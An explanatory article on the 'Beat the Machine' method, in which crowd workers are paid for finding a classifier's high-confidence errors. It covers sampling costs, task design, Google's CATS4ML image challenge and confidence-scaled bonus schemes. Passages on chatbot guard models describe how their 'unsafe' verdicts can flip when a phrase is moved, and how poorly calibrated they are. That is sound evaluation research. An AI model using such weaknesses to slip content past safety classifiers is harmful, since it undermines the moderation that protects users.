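# Paying crowd workers to find a classifier's confident errors: the "Beat the Machine" method

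## What a confident error is and why routine checks miss it

"Beat the Machine" is a method for testing a classifier, a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The organiser pays people, usually crowd workers from an online marketplace, for each input they find that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) introduced the method in *Beat the Machine*, a short workshop paper on two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

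The firm in their example runs a model that takes in a web page and returns a "hate score". Its customers are advertisers whose ads sometimes appear beside racist or antisemitic content despite their agencies' efforts. This hurts the brand and sends the advertiser's money to whoever runs the page. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk by Ipeirotis from the same year (2011), lists some specific requests. A drug company had to avoid pages about swine flu because the American regulator had prohibited it from advertising there. A fast-food chain wanted to avoid pages about obesity and diabetes, and also pages about itself, since 99% of them were negative. Clients wanted such classifiers within days, so the team paid crowd workers to label pages. AdSafe Media, a company in this business, supplied data and expertise for the research. The job still exists, but different models now do it.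 *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini, GPT and Llama models with professional reviewers at sorting online video for advertisers.

### Confident errors and near misses

A classifier gives each label it assigns a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Suppose it labels two pages of racist abuse "benign", one with 55% confidence and the other with 99%. Both labels are wrong, but only the one at 99% is a confident error, since the one at 55% is a near miss.

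Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, give the condition in its cleanest form. For an input with true label y, the classifier returns a predicted label ŷ and a confidence s. The input is a confident error when

ŷ ≠ y and s > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the tester picks. A near miss also has ŷ ≠ y, but its s is low. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, use the same condition, and both papers search only among inputs that received one "critical" label, the label that does most damage when it is wrong. For the advertisers that label is "benign". Most of the literature calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and near misses "known unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld that Attenberg and colleagues put at the head of their paper.

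In both cases an advertisement appears beside the abuse, so the distinction doesn't matter to the advertiser. It matters to the firm, which can act on a low confidence score. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a person who checks a photo only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, so any error with confidence above the threshold goes through unchecked.

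The choice of τ matters because classifiers scale their confidence differently. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, meaning that the confidence they reported exceeded the share of answers they got right. Hu then used temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales a model's confidence with a single fitted number. This shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any label or the order of the items by confidence. After such rescaling, fewer errors clear a threshold of, say, 90%, although the classifier makes the same errors as before. A difference between two classifiers at one fixed threshold may therefore reflect their confidence scales, so it is safer to also compare the errors within an equal share of each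 classifier's most confident answers.

Confident errors tend to cluster. Bansal and Weld picture the inputs as a map on which the classifier draws a border between two classes. Near misses lie along the border, while confident errors fill patches well inside the wrong territory, called blind spots. A typical cause is a mismatch between the training data and the inputs that arrive later. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Because colour alone separates the two classes in those photos, the classifier may learn only colour and then label every white dog a cat with high confidence.

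*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in current guard models, the classifiers that screen text going into and out of a chatbot. The researchers revealed prompts to the guards piece by piece and tracked the probability assigned to "unsafe" after each piece. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse it. The conventional guards were very confident whenever a harmful-looking pattern appeared, even where the pattern was spurious.

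### When errors stay hidden

Attenberg and colleagues wrote for situations that meet four conditions. First, each case has a description (for a web page, its words, links and images) and a yes-or-no answer that nobody would dispute once they knew it. Second, the tester wants to find patterns in the errors, such as a kind of hate speech that the builders never thought of. Third, the correct answer does not become known on its own. Fourth, some of the most important classes or subclasses are very rare.

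The condition about outcomes is the main difference between this problem and ordinary quality control. A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment eventually hears from the customer, and a company that mails an offer eventually sees who responded. When the hate-speech classifier passes a racist page as benign, usually no one tells the firm, so the classifier can run for years over billions of pages without its builders learning what it misses.

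A confident error requires an undisputed true label, and this is the condition real projects have the most trouble meeting. People disagree about borderline cases of hate speech, and even trained labellers apply the same scale differently. In his talk, Ipeirotis showed how AdSafe's own chief executive had labelled sites on a four-step scale for adult content. The executive had rated 80% of the general-audience sites one step too strictly and all of the parental-guidance sites as restricted. If two reasonable judges would label a page differently, a worker who "beats" the classifier with it has found a disagreement about the rules, which may be worth knowing but is not a confident error.

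Hate speech makes up well under 0.1% of web pages, and some forms of it are far rarer than others. For example, Attenberg and colleagues report coming across pages expressing hatred of dwarves and of data miners.

### What a random sample costs

Testing a classifier on held-back labelled data misses confident errors on kinds of input that the data lacks. Ipeirotis's team ran into this problem after paying workers to find example pages for a topic and training classifiers on the results. After a while, the new pages resembled the ones the team already had. Cross-validation, which trains on part of the collection and tests on the rest, showed excellent performance, but the classifiers then failed with high confidence on kinds of page that the collection lacked. Ipeirotis later described the problem to the NYU Center for Data Science as a "closed world" assumption. Most performance metrics share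 this assumption because they measure a model against the data at hand, which may not represent the world.

So the tester has to draw fresh pages from the web. Attenberg and colleagues give an example with 20,000 random pages, 0.1% of which contain hate speech, and a classifier that is right on 95% of the pages in each class.

| | Classifier says "hate speech" | Classifier says "benign" | Total |
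|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 18,982 | 20,000 |

A reviewer who reads all 20,000 pages finds one hate page that the classifier missed and about 1,000 false alarms. (The paper prints "95% error rate" here, but its numbers require 95% accuracy; with a 95% error rate, the classifier would miss 19 of the 20 hate pages.) Skipping the flagged pages hardly helps, because that still leaves 18,982 pages to search for the missed one.

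Finding one miss takes on average 1/(p × m) random pages, where p is the share of pages in the rare class and m is the share of that class that the classifier misses. The better the classifier, the more pages people must check to find each miss. If one page in 1,000 is a hate page and the classifier catches 99% of them, finding one miss takes 100,000 pages. It also takes 100,000 pages to find one example of a form that makes up one hate page in a hundred, even if the classifier misses that form every time.

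The cost depends on who reads the pages. Ipeirotis reported that a student intern labelled 200 adult websites an hour for $15, while workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, the 20,000 pages would cost $1,500 with the intern or about $96 on Mechanical Turk. The $96 doesn't include the repeat labels needed because some workers are unreliable, and it pays for finding only one miss, possibly a near miss. A tester looking for patterns in the errors needs more than one example.

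A confident error like this barely affects overall accuracy. In the table, the missed hate page is one error in a thousand pages, and a program that called every page benign would be 99.9% accurate.

### Why smarter sampling returns near misses

Quality teams know that uniform sampling is inefficient, and the standard remedy in 2011 was stratified sampling. The tester divides the range of the classifier's confidence score into k bands of equal width, then draws N/k random pages from each, for a total of N. Few pages on the web get a middle score, so the tester reads far more uncertain pages than in a uniform sample and finds more errors per page, because uncertain labels are often wrong.

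Sampling equally from each confidence band mostly finds errors near the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 pages, 100 from each of ten bands. The band of pages that the classifier most confidently calls benign may hold nearly the whole web. If one page in 10,000 in that band is a hate page, the expected number of hate pages among the 100 sampled is 0.01. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that, with a capable model in production, it may take millions of samples from its confident predictions to find one error.

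Uncertainty sampling is even less suited to finding confident errors. It is a form of active learning, a family of methods that choose which inputs are worth paying a person to label. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled inputs, the tester sends those with the lowest confidence to human labellers, and their answers are added to the training data. *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases* (2012) argues that labelling an input on which the classifier is highly confident "wastes resources", because the crowd will most likely agree with the classifier. That is right on average, but confident errors are the exceptions, and a procedure that strictly follows this rule will never ask about them. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that active learning cannot be used to discover them.

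Errors found per page is a misleading way to judge a review team, because the team can always raise that number by reading more low-confidence pages. If it reads only those pages, it finds the most errors possible but misses every confident one.

None of this makes reviewing low-confidence inputs a mistake. In Hu's test, sending the least confident half of the items to a person lowered the error rate on the remaining half for every model, though by very different amounts. What remains in the confident half is the problem. One of the models, OLMo-2-7B, had the smallest overall gap between confidence and accuracy of the five that Hu ranked, and it also let through 54% of the harmful items. Its confidence was far less reliable on harmful items than on benign ones, and the average over both concealed this. (These were small open-weight models, so the figures do not carry over to the strongest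 systems of 2026.)

### Searching for failures, and when it pays

Companies hire "white hat" hackers to find weak points in their systems before criminals do. Attenberg and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers by paying people to look for pages that will defeat them. This avoids the factor p in the formula, because a random draw finds a hate page less than once in a thousand tries, while a person can start from the sites, languages and slang where such pages tend to appear. In the first trials, these searches produced errors at a higher rate than stratified sampling and found many more severe ones. People can also bring in material from outside any existing collection, whereas algorithms such as the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues search only a fixed test set for confident errors. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that he was applying the approach to misconduct in financial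 institutions, where the records hold only past cases and teams of independent analysts try to think of ones that nobody has caught yet.

A challenge is worth the money when the class that matters is rare, misses have serious consequences, nobody reports them, and a trusted person can determine the true label of what the workers submit. The case is much weaker when the class is common. If a tenth of the inputs belong to the class and the classifier misses a tenth of those, a hundred random inputs contain one miss on average, and an afternoon of reading will show the main patterns. Gross failures can also be found without a challenge if labelled examples exist. Hu's 1,400 items, half of them harmful, were enough to expose a model that missed 54%. Where a firm learns the true outcomes anyway, as with card fraud, it can study its own records first.

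The choice of method also depends on the purpose. Bansal and Weld think active learning is likely the better tool for improving a classifier's overall performance, and Attenberg and colleagues see a use for both approaches. A firm that needs to know how often its classifier errs must still draw a random sample, however tedious that is. Workers in a challenge pick pages they expect to fool the classifier, so the share of errors among those pages doesn't estimate the share on the web.

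## What the workers are asked to do

In his 2011 talk, Ipeirotis described the task as finding a web address that the classifier will label wrongly and another person will label correctly. The second condition rules out pages on which people disagree. It also means that each submission needs a judge, a trusted person who decides its true label. Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to turn these conditions into a task that brought in the errors they wanted, and their paper describes the failed ones.

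### The 2011 task and its redesigns

In the first version, workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned a token amount for submitting pages and a much larger bonus for each page that the classifier had mislabelled. Judges labelled the pages, and the team compared the judges' labels with the classifier's.

The workers had little trouble finding pages that the classifier got wrong, but they then waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a judge's verdict. Until it came, they could not tell whether they were doing well or whether to look for more pages of the same kind.

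The team responded by classifying each address as soon as a worker entered it. The screen showed a message such as "The machine believes that this URL contains hate speech" and asked whether this was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page and received provisional points. Once a judge confirmed the error, the points became permanent and the worker got the money immediately. Workers still had to wait for the judge, but they now saw the classifier's label at once and could drop a correctly labelled page before it took up a judge's time.

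In this version, workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech. Attenberg and colleagues wanted the opposite error, hate speech that the classifier passed as benign, but those pages were much harder to find. The earlier example of 20,000 random pages had 999 false alarms and only one missed hate page. Both errors earned the same bonus, so workers had no reason to look for the harder one.

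Other workers submitted random addresses and always claimed that the label was wrong, even though the classifier had it right. A false claim takes seconds to make, and the worker is paid whenever a judge accepts it by mistake.

Attenberg and colleagues dealt with both problems by splitting the task in two. In one task, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier labelled benign, and in the other, only for benign pages that it labelled offensive. Workers found this easier to understand, and the system could reject many submissions without a judge. A page that the classifier clearly labels as hate speech cannot be a missed hate page, so the system rejects it immediately from the task for missed hate speech. In the earlier version, workers had an incentive to call such pages harmless and hope that the judge would agree.

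The split removes the many easy false alarms and lets an organiser decide how much to spend on each kind of error. It does not stop every false claim. A worker in the task for missed hate speech can still enter a recipe page, which the classifier correctly labels benign, and claim that it contains hate speech. The benign label fits the task, so only a judge can reject the claim.

In the last redesign, the bonus stopped being a fixed sum and rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong label.

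### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a worker opens the final version of the task for finding missed hate speech. She knows of a forum whose members use a coded insult for an ethnic group, finds a thread full of it and pastes the thread's URL into the task. The system classifies the page and shows her the label "benign". If the system had clearly labeled the page "hate speech", the attempt would have ended and she would have gone back to searching.

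She now has to decide whether the classifier is wrong. She reads the thread, concludes that anyone who understood the insult would call it hate speech, and submits the page. The system gives her provisional points, and she can keep searching while a judge reviews the page. If the judge labels it hate speech, the points become permanent and she receives her bonus; otherwise, she keeps only the token payment.

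The coded insult also shows a weakness of this arrangement, because a judge who does not know the code may see an ordinary conversation and reject a real error, perhaps of a kind the builders never thought of. Letting workers explain each claim in a sentence would help, although dishonest workers could use the explanation to argue for false claims.

### Searching the web or writing new text

The 2011 workers searched the live web. This suits a classifier that screens web pages, because every error they find is a real page that an advertisement could appear beside. But searching takes time, and a page may change or disappear before the judge opens it. Searching also works only for inputs that the public can see, which rules out a bank's transaction records or a hospital's scans.

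Workers can also write the input themselves. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, Vandenhof (2019) had software learn readable rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident answers. Each worker saw one rule and tried to write an example that fits the rule but belongs to the other class. For example, if the rule were that any film review containing the word "masterpiece" is positive, a worker could write that the critics called the film a masterpiece but she walked out after twenty minutes.

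Writing examples gives workers a definite target and spares them the search. It also works where real inputs are private. Its weakness is that a written example may defeat the classifier without resembling any input the classifier will receive in use. Google Research makes a similar distinction for images. Software can add patterns to a picture that people cannot perceive but that make a classifier fail, which is useful for learning how an attacker might exploit the classifier. Unmanipulated pictures are better for learning how it fails in daily use. A worker's invented review lies in between, since a real reviewer might well write it, but nobody knows how often.

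The rules also limit what workers find. The rules only approximate the classifier, and a worker trying to contradict one of them has no reason to think about inputs that no rule describes.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

Searching and writing both require workers to come up with the input, which is harder with images than with text. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, argue that it is unrealistic to ask workers to create images that a classifier gets wrong, and that even searching the web for such images is too difficult to scale. Their method instead has workers go through images from an existing collection.

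Software can also choose which inputs a person checks. The algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues sorts a test set into groups of similar inputs and has a person label a few at a time. It requests more labels from groups where errors have turned up but still tries the others. In one test, the classifier had learned from reviews of electronics, and the algorithm looked for its errors among book reviews. The person only labels what the algorithm presents and doesn't need any idea where the classifier might fail.

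Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, gave workers more to do. Their software picked a varied set of possibly unusual images from a large unlabelled pool. Workers rated each one on a seven-point scale from highly typical to highly atypical, and gave reasons for the atypical ones. The researchers worried that workers' own sense of what is unusual might have little to do with what was in a classifier's training data, so the screen also showed similar-looking images, representative images of the class and a random selection from it. Across 10,000 images, the most common reason was unusual content (odd objects, or ordinary ones in odd places), ahead of poor image quality or hidden objects. Commercial image-recognition services did badly on the atypical images. The ratings do not depend on any one classifier, so several teams could use them, but each team would still have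 to run its classifier on the atypical images to find out which ones the classifier gets wrong.

A pool helps the organiser because the inputs are real, the system can label all of them in advance, and duplicates are easy to spot. But workers cannot find a kind of error that has no examples in the pool, so a pool brings back the "closed world" that Ipeirotis was trying to escape.

### Google's image challenge of 2021

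In early 2021, Google researchers ran CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), a public challenge in which participants chose the images themselves. *Data Excellence for AI* credits the work of Attenberg and colleagues as the inspiration for the challenge. The images came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures. Software had labelled them from a list of some 20,000 labels, and people had verified only a small portion. The organisers selected 1.3 million images and 24 target labels, including "muffin", "lipstick", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving". They avoided controversial subjects but deliberately included labels that people could interpret in different ways.

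The organisers' slides, *CATS4ML* (2021), describe the steps. Participants registered, downloaded the data and browsed the collection by label, looking for pictures that seemed likely to confuse a classifier. A search for "muffin", for instance, returned pictures that might not contain a muffin. Participants listed the image-label pairs they found in a file, uploaded it within a quota and waited for the leaderboard to update. They could keep submitting until 30 April.

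A picture-label pair earned points when human raters' votes disagreed with the average score that several image classifiers gave the label. One picture could earn points under two labels. In the slides' example, the classifiers labeled a picture a doughnut and not a bagel, while the raters did the reverse, so both labels earned points. A picture that both the classifiers and the raters labeled a muffin earned nothing.

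Participants in Google's challenge had less information than workers had under the final 2011 design. They could see the labels that came with Open Images, but had to wait to learn how the scoring models did. They were also not paid. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) reported that Google offered no prizes, would name a winner, and was looking for researchers and developers rather than the general public.

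Ten people took part, eight from academia and two from industry, across five countries (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023, *Is a picture of a bird a bird*). *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account and covers 23 of the labels. The participants submitted more than 14,000 pairs, of which 13,683 were valid. More than a fifth of the valid pairs were duplicates, and removing them left 10,668.

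Nineteen raters in the United States, India and Canada then answered whether the label applied to each image. Where people and models disagreed, or people disagreed among themselves, another fourteen raters looked at the image and its label. The researchers counted an answer as clear when at least 66% of the raters gave it, and compared the clear answers with the output of six image classifiers.

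| Result | Pairs | Share of unique pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters gave no clear answer | 4,104 | 38.5% |
| Clear answer, no model wrong | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Clear answer, one to five models wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Clear answer, all six models wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

About 45% of the unique pairs were errors by at least one model. Parrish and colleagues counted how many models got each pair wrong, not how confident the models were, so some errors may be near misses. All six models were variants of one design that Google developed between 2015 and 2022, so the figures are weak evidence about the image models of 2026.

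The condition that another person should label the input correctly caused the most trouble. Although the organisers had chosen harmless labels, more than a third of the pairs had no clear answer. Raters disagreed or were unsure about a sports mascot, a whole roast chicken and a painting of a bird. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters said "bird" applied, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. Parrish and colleagues expect more ambiguity for subjective labels such as violence or pornography. An organiser who wants confident errors has to settle such cases in the instructions, for example by stating whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird.

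The wording of the question may matter as well. The first group of raters answered whether the label was in the image. The second group saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct, as workers did on the 2011 screen. Of the 8,326 pairs that both groups rated, 35.8% changed category, nearly always into or out of "no clear answer". Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. The two groups were different people and the second had no Canadians, so the wording probably explains only part of the change. An organiser can reduce the risk of influencing workers by asking for their own label before showing the classifier's.

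Participants were free to choose their labels, and 26% of the unique pairs were for "bird". Parrish and colleagues suggest this was because birds were plentiful in the collection, easy to browse and familiar to everyone. The kind of error also varied by label. Among the pairs with a clear answer, 428 of the 447 for "muffin" showed no muffin, while 1,305 of the 1,348 for "bird" did show a bird. Classifier errors on these pairs were therefore usually false positives for "muffin" and false negatives for "bird". The 2011 team had already found that workers submit whichever kind of error is easiest to find unless the task specifies one.

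Of the 710 pairs that all six models got wrong, raters attributed 55% to a visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird, 33% to an unusual depiction and 30% to a misleading background. A pair could have more than one cause. The organisers also turned the submissions into a test set for other image classifiers (Paritosh, 2021, *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*).

Ten unpaid people found thousands of image errors in a few months, so the objection by Han and colleagues does not apply to choosing from a pool. They did not intend it to, and the result fits their preference for existing collections. The challenge moved much of the work from finding errors to checking them. Each unique pair received nineteen ratings, and 8,326 of them received fourteen more, for a total of about 320,000 ratings, or 30 per pair. A firm with one trusted judge per submission would need far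 fewer ratings, but it could not detect that more than a third of the pairs were ambiguous.

The part of the objection about making images is out of date, because anyone can now type a sentence into an image generator and get a picture of a muffin shaped like a dog. But such a picture has the same weakness as a written review, since the classifier may never have to classify anything like it.

### Crowd workers or experts

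Attenberg and colleagues used untrained workers, and more than a quarter of the pages the workers submitted were real errors. White hat hackers need expertise in computer security, but these workers need no special knowledge to see that the classifier is wrong, because most adults recognise hate speech and pornography. A large crowd also knows more languages and more parts of the web than a small team does. Ipeirotis gave multilingual pornography as an example of a weakness in the classifier that workers found and kept exploiting.

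In his later project on financial misconduct, analysts with significant expertise in the field propose the cases, he told the NYU Center for Data Science. Crowd workers could not do this job because the records are private and few people know how a trader might hide a loss.

Employing experts also changes the task. The analysts have no public pages to search, so they have to invent cases. Someone must turn each idea into a record the classifier can read, with amounts, dates and accounts. The judge has to be an expert too, because a lay judge cannot tell an unusual but legal transaction from misconduct. An organiser who pays two experts for every case can afford far fewer submissions than one who pays a crowd.

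A small trial can help an organiser choose workers. The organiser gives candidates a few dozen inputs whose true labels are known, without showing the classifier's answers, and checks how many they label correctly. People who often get these wrong will not know when they have beaten the classifier, so they will send the judge many mistaken claims in good faith.

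## Setting the bonus by the classifier's confidence

Attenberg and colleagues first paid a flat bonus, so a worker who found a page of racist abuse that the classifier called benign with 51% confidence earned as much as one who found an abusive page that it called benign with 99% confidence. Their final design paid more for the 99% error.

### The 2011 payoff scheme

Workers received 1 cent for every five addresses they entered. They earned the full bonus of 1,000 points, or 50 cents, for an error the classifier made with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for an error at 75%. They also earned a small bonus for pages on which the classifier was right but unsure, for example when it gave a page containing hate speech a 60% chance of containing it.

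Taken literally, the bonus in cents for a wrong label with confidence s, written as a fraction, is

b(s) = 50 × s.

This gives 37.5 cents at 75% and 27.5 cents at 55%. Attenberg and colleagues do not publish the full schedule, so other readings are possible. They may have started the scale at 50%, the lowest confidence a two-class classifier can have in the label it chooses, in which case an error at 75% would have paid 25 cents.

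They don't give the size of the small bonus either. In their abstract, they describe the reward as proportional to the size of the classifier's error. If the error is measured as the probability the classifier gave to the wrong class, the page at 60% would have earned 20 cents, because the classifier gave "benign" a probability of 40%. That is a lot for a bonus they call small, so the real amount was probably lower.

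The base payment is only 20 cents per hundred addresses, so it hardly affects a worker's choices. Almost all the money is in the bonus, and how the bonus varies with the classifier's confidence determines which pages are worth looking for.

### What a worker earns per try

In this example, which uses invented success rates, a worker knows two kinds of page that the classifier sometimes gets wrong. One is forum threads that mix insults with ordinary talk. The classifier misclassifies these in one try out of three, but with only 55% confidence. The other is threads that use a coded insult, which it misclassifies with full confidence but in only one try out of ten.

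Under the proportional scheme, the mixed threads earn her 27.5 × 1/3, or about 9 cents a try, and the coded ones earn 50 × 1/10, or 5 cents. Under the old flat bonus, the mixed threads would have earned her almost 17 cents a try and the coded ones the same 5 cents. Proportional pay therefore reduces the advantage of near misses, but they still pay better, so she will sensibly look for them.

Let q be the share of tries that succeed and b the bonus, with the subscripts c for confident errors and n for near misses. Confident errors pay better when

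b_c / b_n > q_n / q_c.

In the example, the bonus for a confident error is 1.8 times the bonus for a near miss, but near misses are 3.3 times as easy to find. The worker would switch to the coded threads only if she succeeded on more than 18% of her tries with them. Because a two-class classifier never chooses a label with less than 50% confidence, b_c / b_n can't exceed 2 under the proportional formula. The scheme therefore steers workers towards confident errors only when near misses are less than twice as easy to find, and in most challenges the difference is probably much larger.

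The formula assumes that all tries take the same time. If they don't, the organiser should compare earnings per minute.

The small bonus for uncertain but correct labels makes the problem worse, because it pays people to search near the border. Suppose the bonus is 5 cents and, whenever the worker fails with a mixed thread, the classifier has correctly called it hate speech with little confidence. Her earnings from mixed threads then rise from about 9 to 12.5 cents a try. The bonus may still be worth paying to newcomers, to show them that they are getting close.

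Workers in the 2011 task could not choose pages by confidence directly, because the screen showed only the label. But if their provisional points followed the schedule, a worker would soon notice that one kind of thread earned 550 points and another 1,000, and could work out which was the better use of her time.

### Cut-offs and steeper bonuses

An organiser can make confident errors more attractive with a cut-off, which pays nothing for errors below, say, 90% confidence. Another way is a bonus that rises with the square of the confidence above 50%:

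b(s) = 50 × ((s − 0.5) / 0.5)².

This still pays 50 cents at full confidence but only 32 cents at 90%, 12.5 cents at 75% and half a cent at 55%. The table extends the example with invented success rates for errors at 75% and 90%. It assumes the cut-off scheme pays the proportional bonus at 90% confidence and above.

| Confidence in the wrong label | Tries that succeed | Flat bonus | Proportional | Cut-off at 90% | Squared |
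|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 in 3 | 16.7¢ | 9.2¢ | 0 | 0.2¢ |
| 75% | 1 in 5 | 10.0¢ | 7.5¢ | 0 | 2.5¢ |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 6.3¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.6¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 100% | 1 in 10 | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ |

The cut-off removes the near misses, but workers then earn the most by aiming just above it. Only the squared bonus makes fully confident errors the best-paid target. This result depends on the success rates. If one try in six succeeded at 90% confidence, errors at that level would pay 5.3 cents a try and workers would prefer them. An organiser can estimate the rates from a pilot, then choose a bonus curve steep enough to make up for the lower success rates at high confidence.

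In his 2011 talk, Ipeirotis criticised the use of thresholds in paying people to label pages. He argued that good workers have no reason to do better than the threshold requires, and that decent workers who fall just short lose their jobs although their work is useful. Both objections also apply to a cut-off on confidence. An error the classifier makes with 88% confidence is worth knowing about, but its finder gets nothing if the cut-off is higher.

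The cut-off may also drive workers away. If one try in ten succeeds, about one worker in eight will make twenty tries without earning a bonus, and near misses no longer earn anything. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, saw a possible sign of this in a proofreading task on Mechanical Turk. They offered workers a $1 bonus for finding a given share of the typing errors that other workers had found. With the share at 25% or 75%, workers found about one more error, out of twenty in the text, than those with no bonus, although the gain at 25% was statistically weak. With the share at 100%, the result did not differ reliably from having no bonus, perhaps because some workers thought the bonus was out of reach and gave up. I would expect more people to give up in a challenge, because a worker there may find nothing for an hour, while every proofreader can find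 a few typing errors.

Raising the top bonus makes up for the lost income. In the example, the worker's best option pays about 9 cents a try under the proportional scheme but 5 cents under the squared one. A top bonus of 92 cents would bring it back to about 9 cents. That bonus is still far less than the roughly $96 it costs to find one missed hate page by labelling random pages on Mechanical Turk.

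A higher top bonus also makes false claims more profitable, because the classifier is usually very confident that an ordinary harmless page is harmless. If a judge wrongly accepts one recipe page in fifty as hate speech, a worker paid a 92-cent bonus earns almost 2 cents on average for each recipe page submitted. Each submission takes only a few seconds, so this may pay better than honest searching, and steeper bonuses therefore require more accurate judges.

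*WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) used a steep bonus in practice. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a set of images, wrote a one-word cue and marked the images it suited. A model and three other people then guessed which images the worker had marked. If the people mostly guessed right, the worker earned a bonus that depended on how far off the model's guess was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

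| Score for fooling the model | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 |
| 50 to 59 | 3¢ |
| 60 to 66 | 7¢ |
| 67 to 79 | 18¢ |
| 80 or more | 27¢ |

The score measures how wrong the model was and doesn't depend on its confidence, but the bonus grows faster than the score, as a challenge needs. Raising the score from 60 to 80 almost quadruples the bonus.

Some workers said that the bonus made them try harder, and one said that it was too small to matter. Another sometimes gave up on writing a good cue and instead used words such as "human" or "male", which they knew the model almost always got wrong. A steep bonus encourages this, since the surest way to earn the top rate is to repeat an error that has already earned a bonus. Organisers who want varied errors therefore have to pay for novelty as well.

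### Getting a score from a language model

All of these schemes need a confidence score, and many current guard models don't produce one directly. They are language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains how to derive a probability from the model's logits, the raw scores that it computes for every possible next word or word fragment. The organiser takes the logits z for the two label words and converts them:

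P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

If the logit is 6 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", the probability of "safe" is 98.2%. If the text is actually hate speech, the proportional scheme would pay the worker who found it 49 cents. Some models use other label words, such as "yes" and "no", so the organiser has to read the logits for the words that the model was trained to write.

Some hosted models return only the text of their answer. An organiser can run the same input several times and count how often each label comes up, but ten runs can't separate 95% confidence from 99%. When a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning may already determine the label, so the label word gets a probability near 100% even in doubtful cases.

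### Calibration as a condition for fair pay

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts labelled examples into bands by confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct labels, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of examples.

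A payoff scheme can fail if the classifier is poorly calibrated. If an overconfident classifier reports at least 98% confidence for nearly every page, near misses earn almost as much as confident errors and the bonus is flat again. All six models in Hu's 2026 test were overconfident, so an organiser should expect this problem.

Pay also depends on whether anyone has corrected the classifier's confidence scores. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls a page benign with 99% confidence, and temperature scaling with a temperature of 3 lowers this to 82%. The proportional bonus falls from 49.5 to 41 cents and the squared bonus from 48 to 21 cents, while under a 90% cut-off the worker loses the whole payment. If one challenge covers two classifiers and only one has corrected scores, workers will move to the other, regardless of which classifier's errors the firm most needs to know about.

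The organiser should therefore correct the scores before the challenge opens and keep the classifier and the pay schedule fixed until the round ends. The correction may not hold for kinds of page missing from its labelled examples, which are the kinds the challenge is meant to find.

Paying by rank avoids the need for labelled examples. The organiser runs the classifier on a large random sample of pages and bases the bonus on the share that received a lower confidence than the worker's page. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the pages, so it doesn't change this bonus. The organiser can also use rank to set a practical cut-off for the bonus. If reviewers already read the 5% of pages with the lowest confidence, they would miss errors outside that 5%, so the organiser can start paying there.

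### Experiments that varied pay

In the 2011 trials, the classifier was fully confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. This doesn't show that the payoff scheme worked, because Attenberg and colleagues did not run the same task with a flat bonus for comparison.

The best field evidence for steeper pay comes from software security. Google pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the eighteen months before the change with the six months after it. Outside researchers found three more top-tier flaws a month after the change, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google programmes whose rewards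 stayed the same showed no significant change.

Wang and colleagues also found that the programme did not attract more newcomers after the change, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Researchers already taking part found more top-tier flaws than before, which is the shift in effort that a steep bonus should produce in a challenge. However, Google did not assign the rewards at random, and many of these researchers are professionals who can choose between several companies' programmes. Crowd workers looking for hate speech may have no harder kind of search to switch to.

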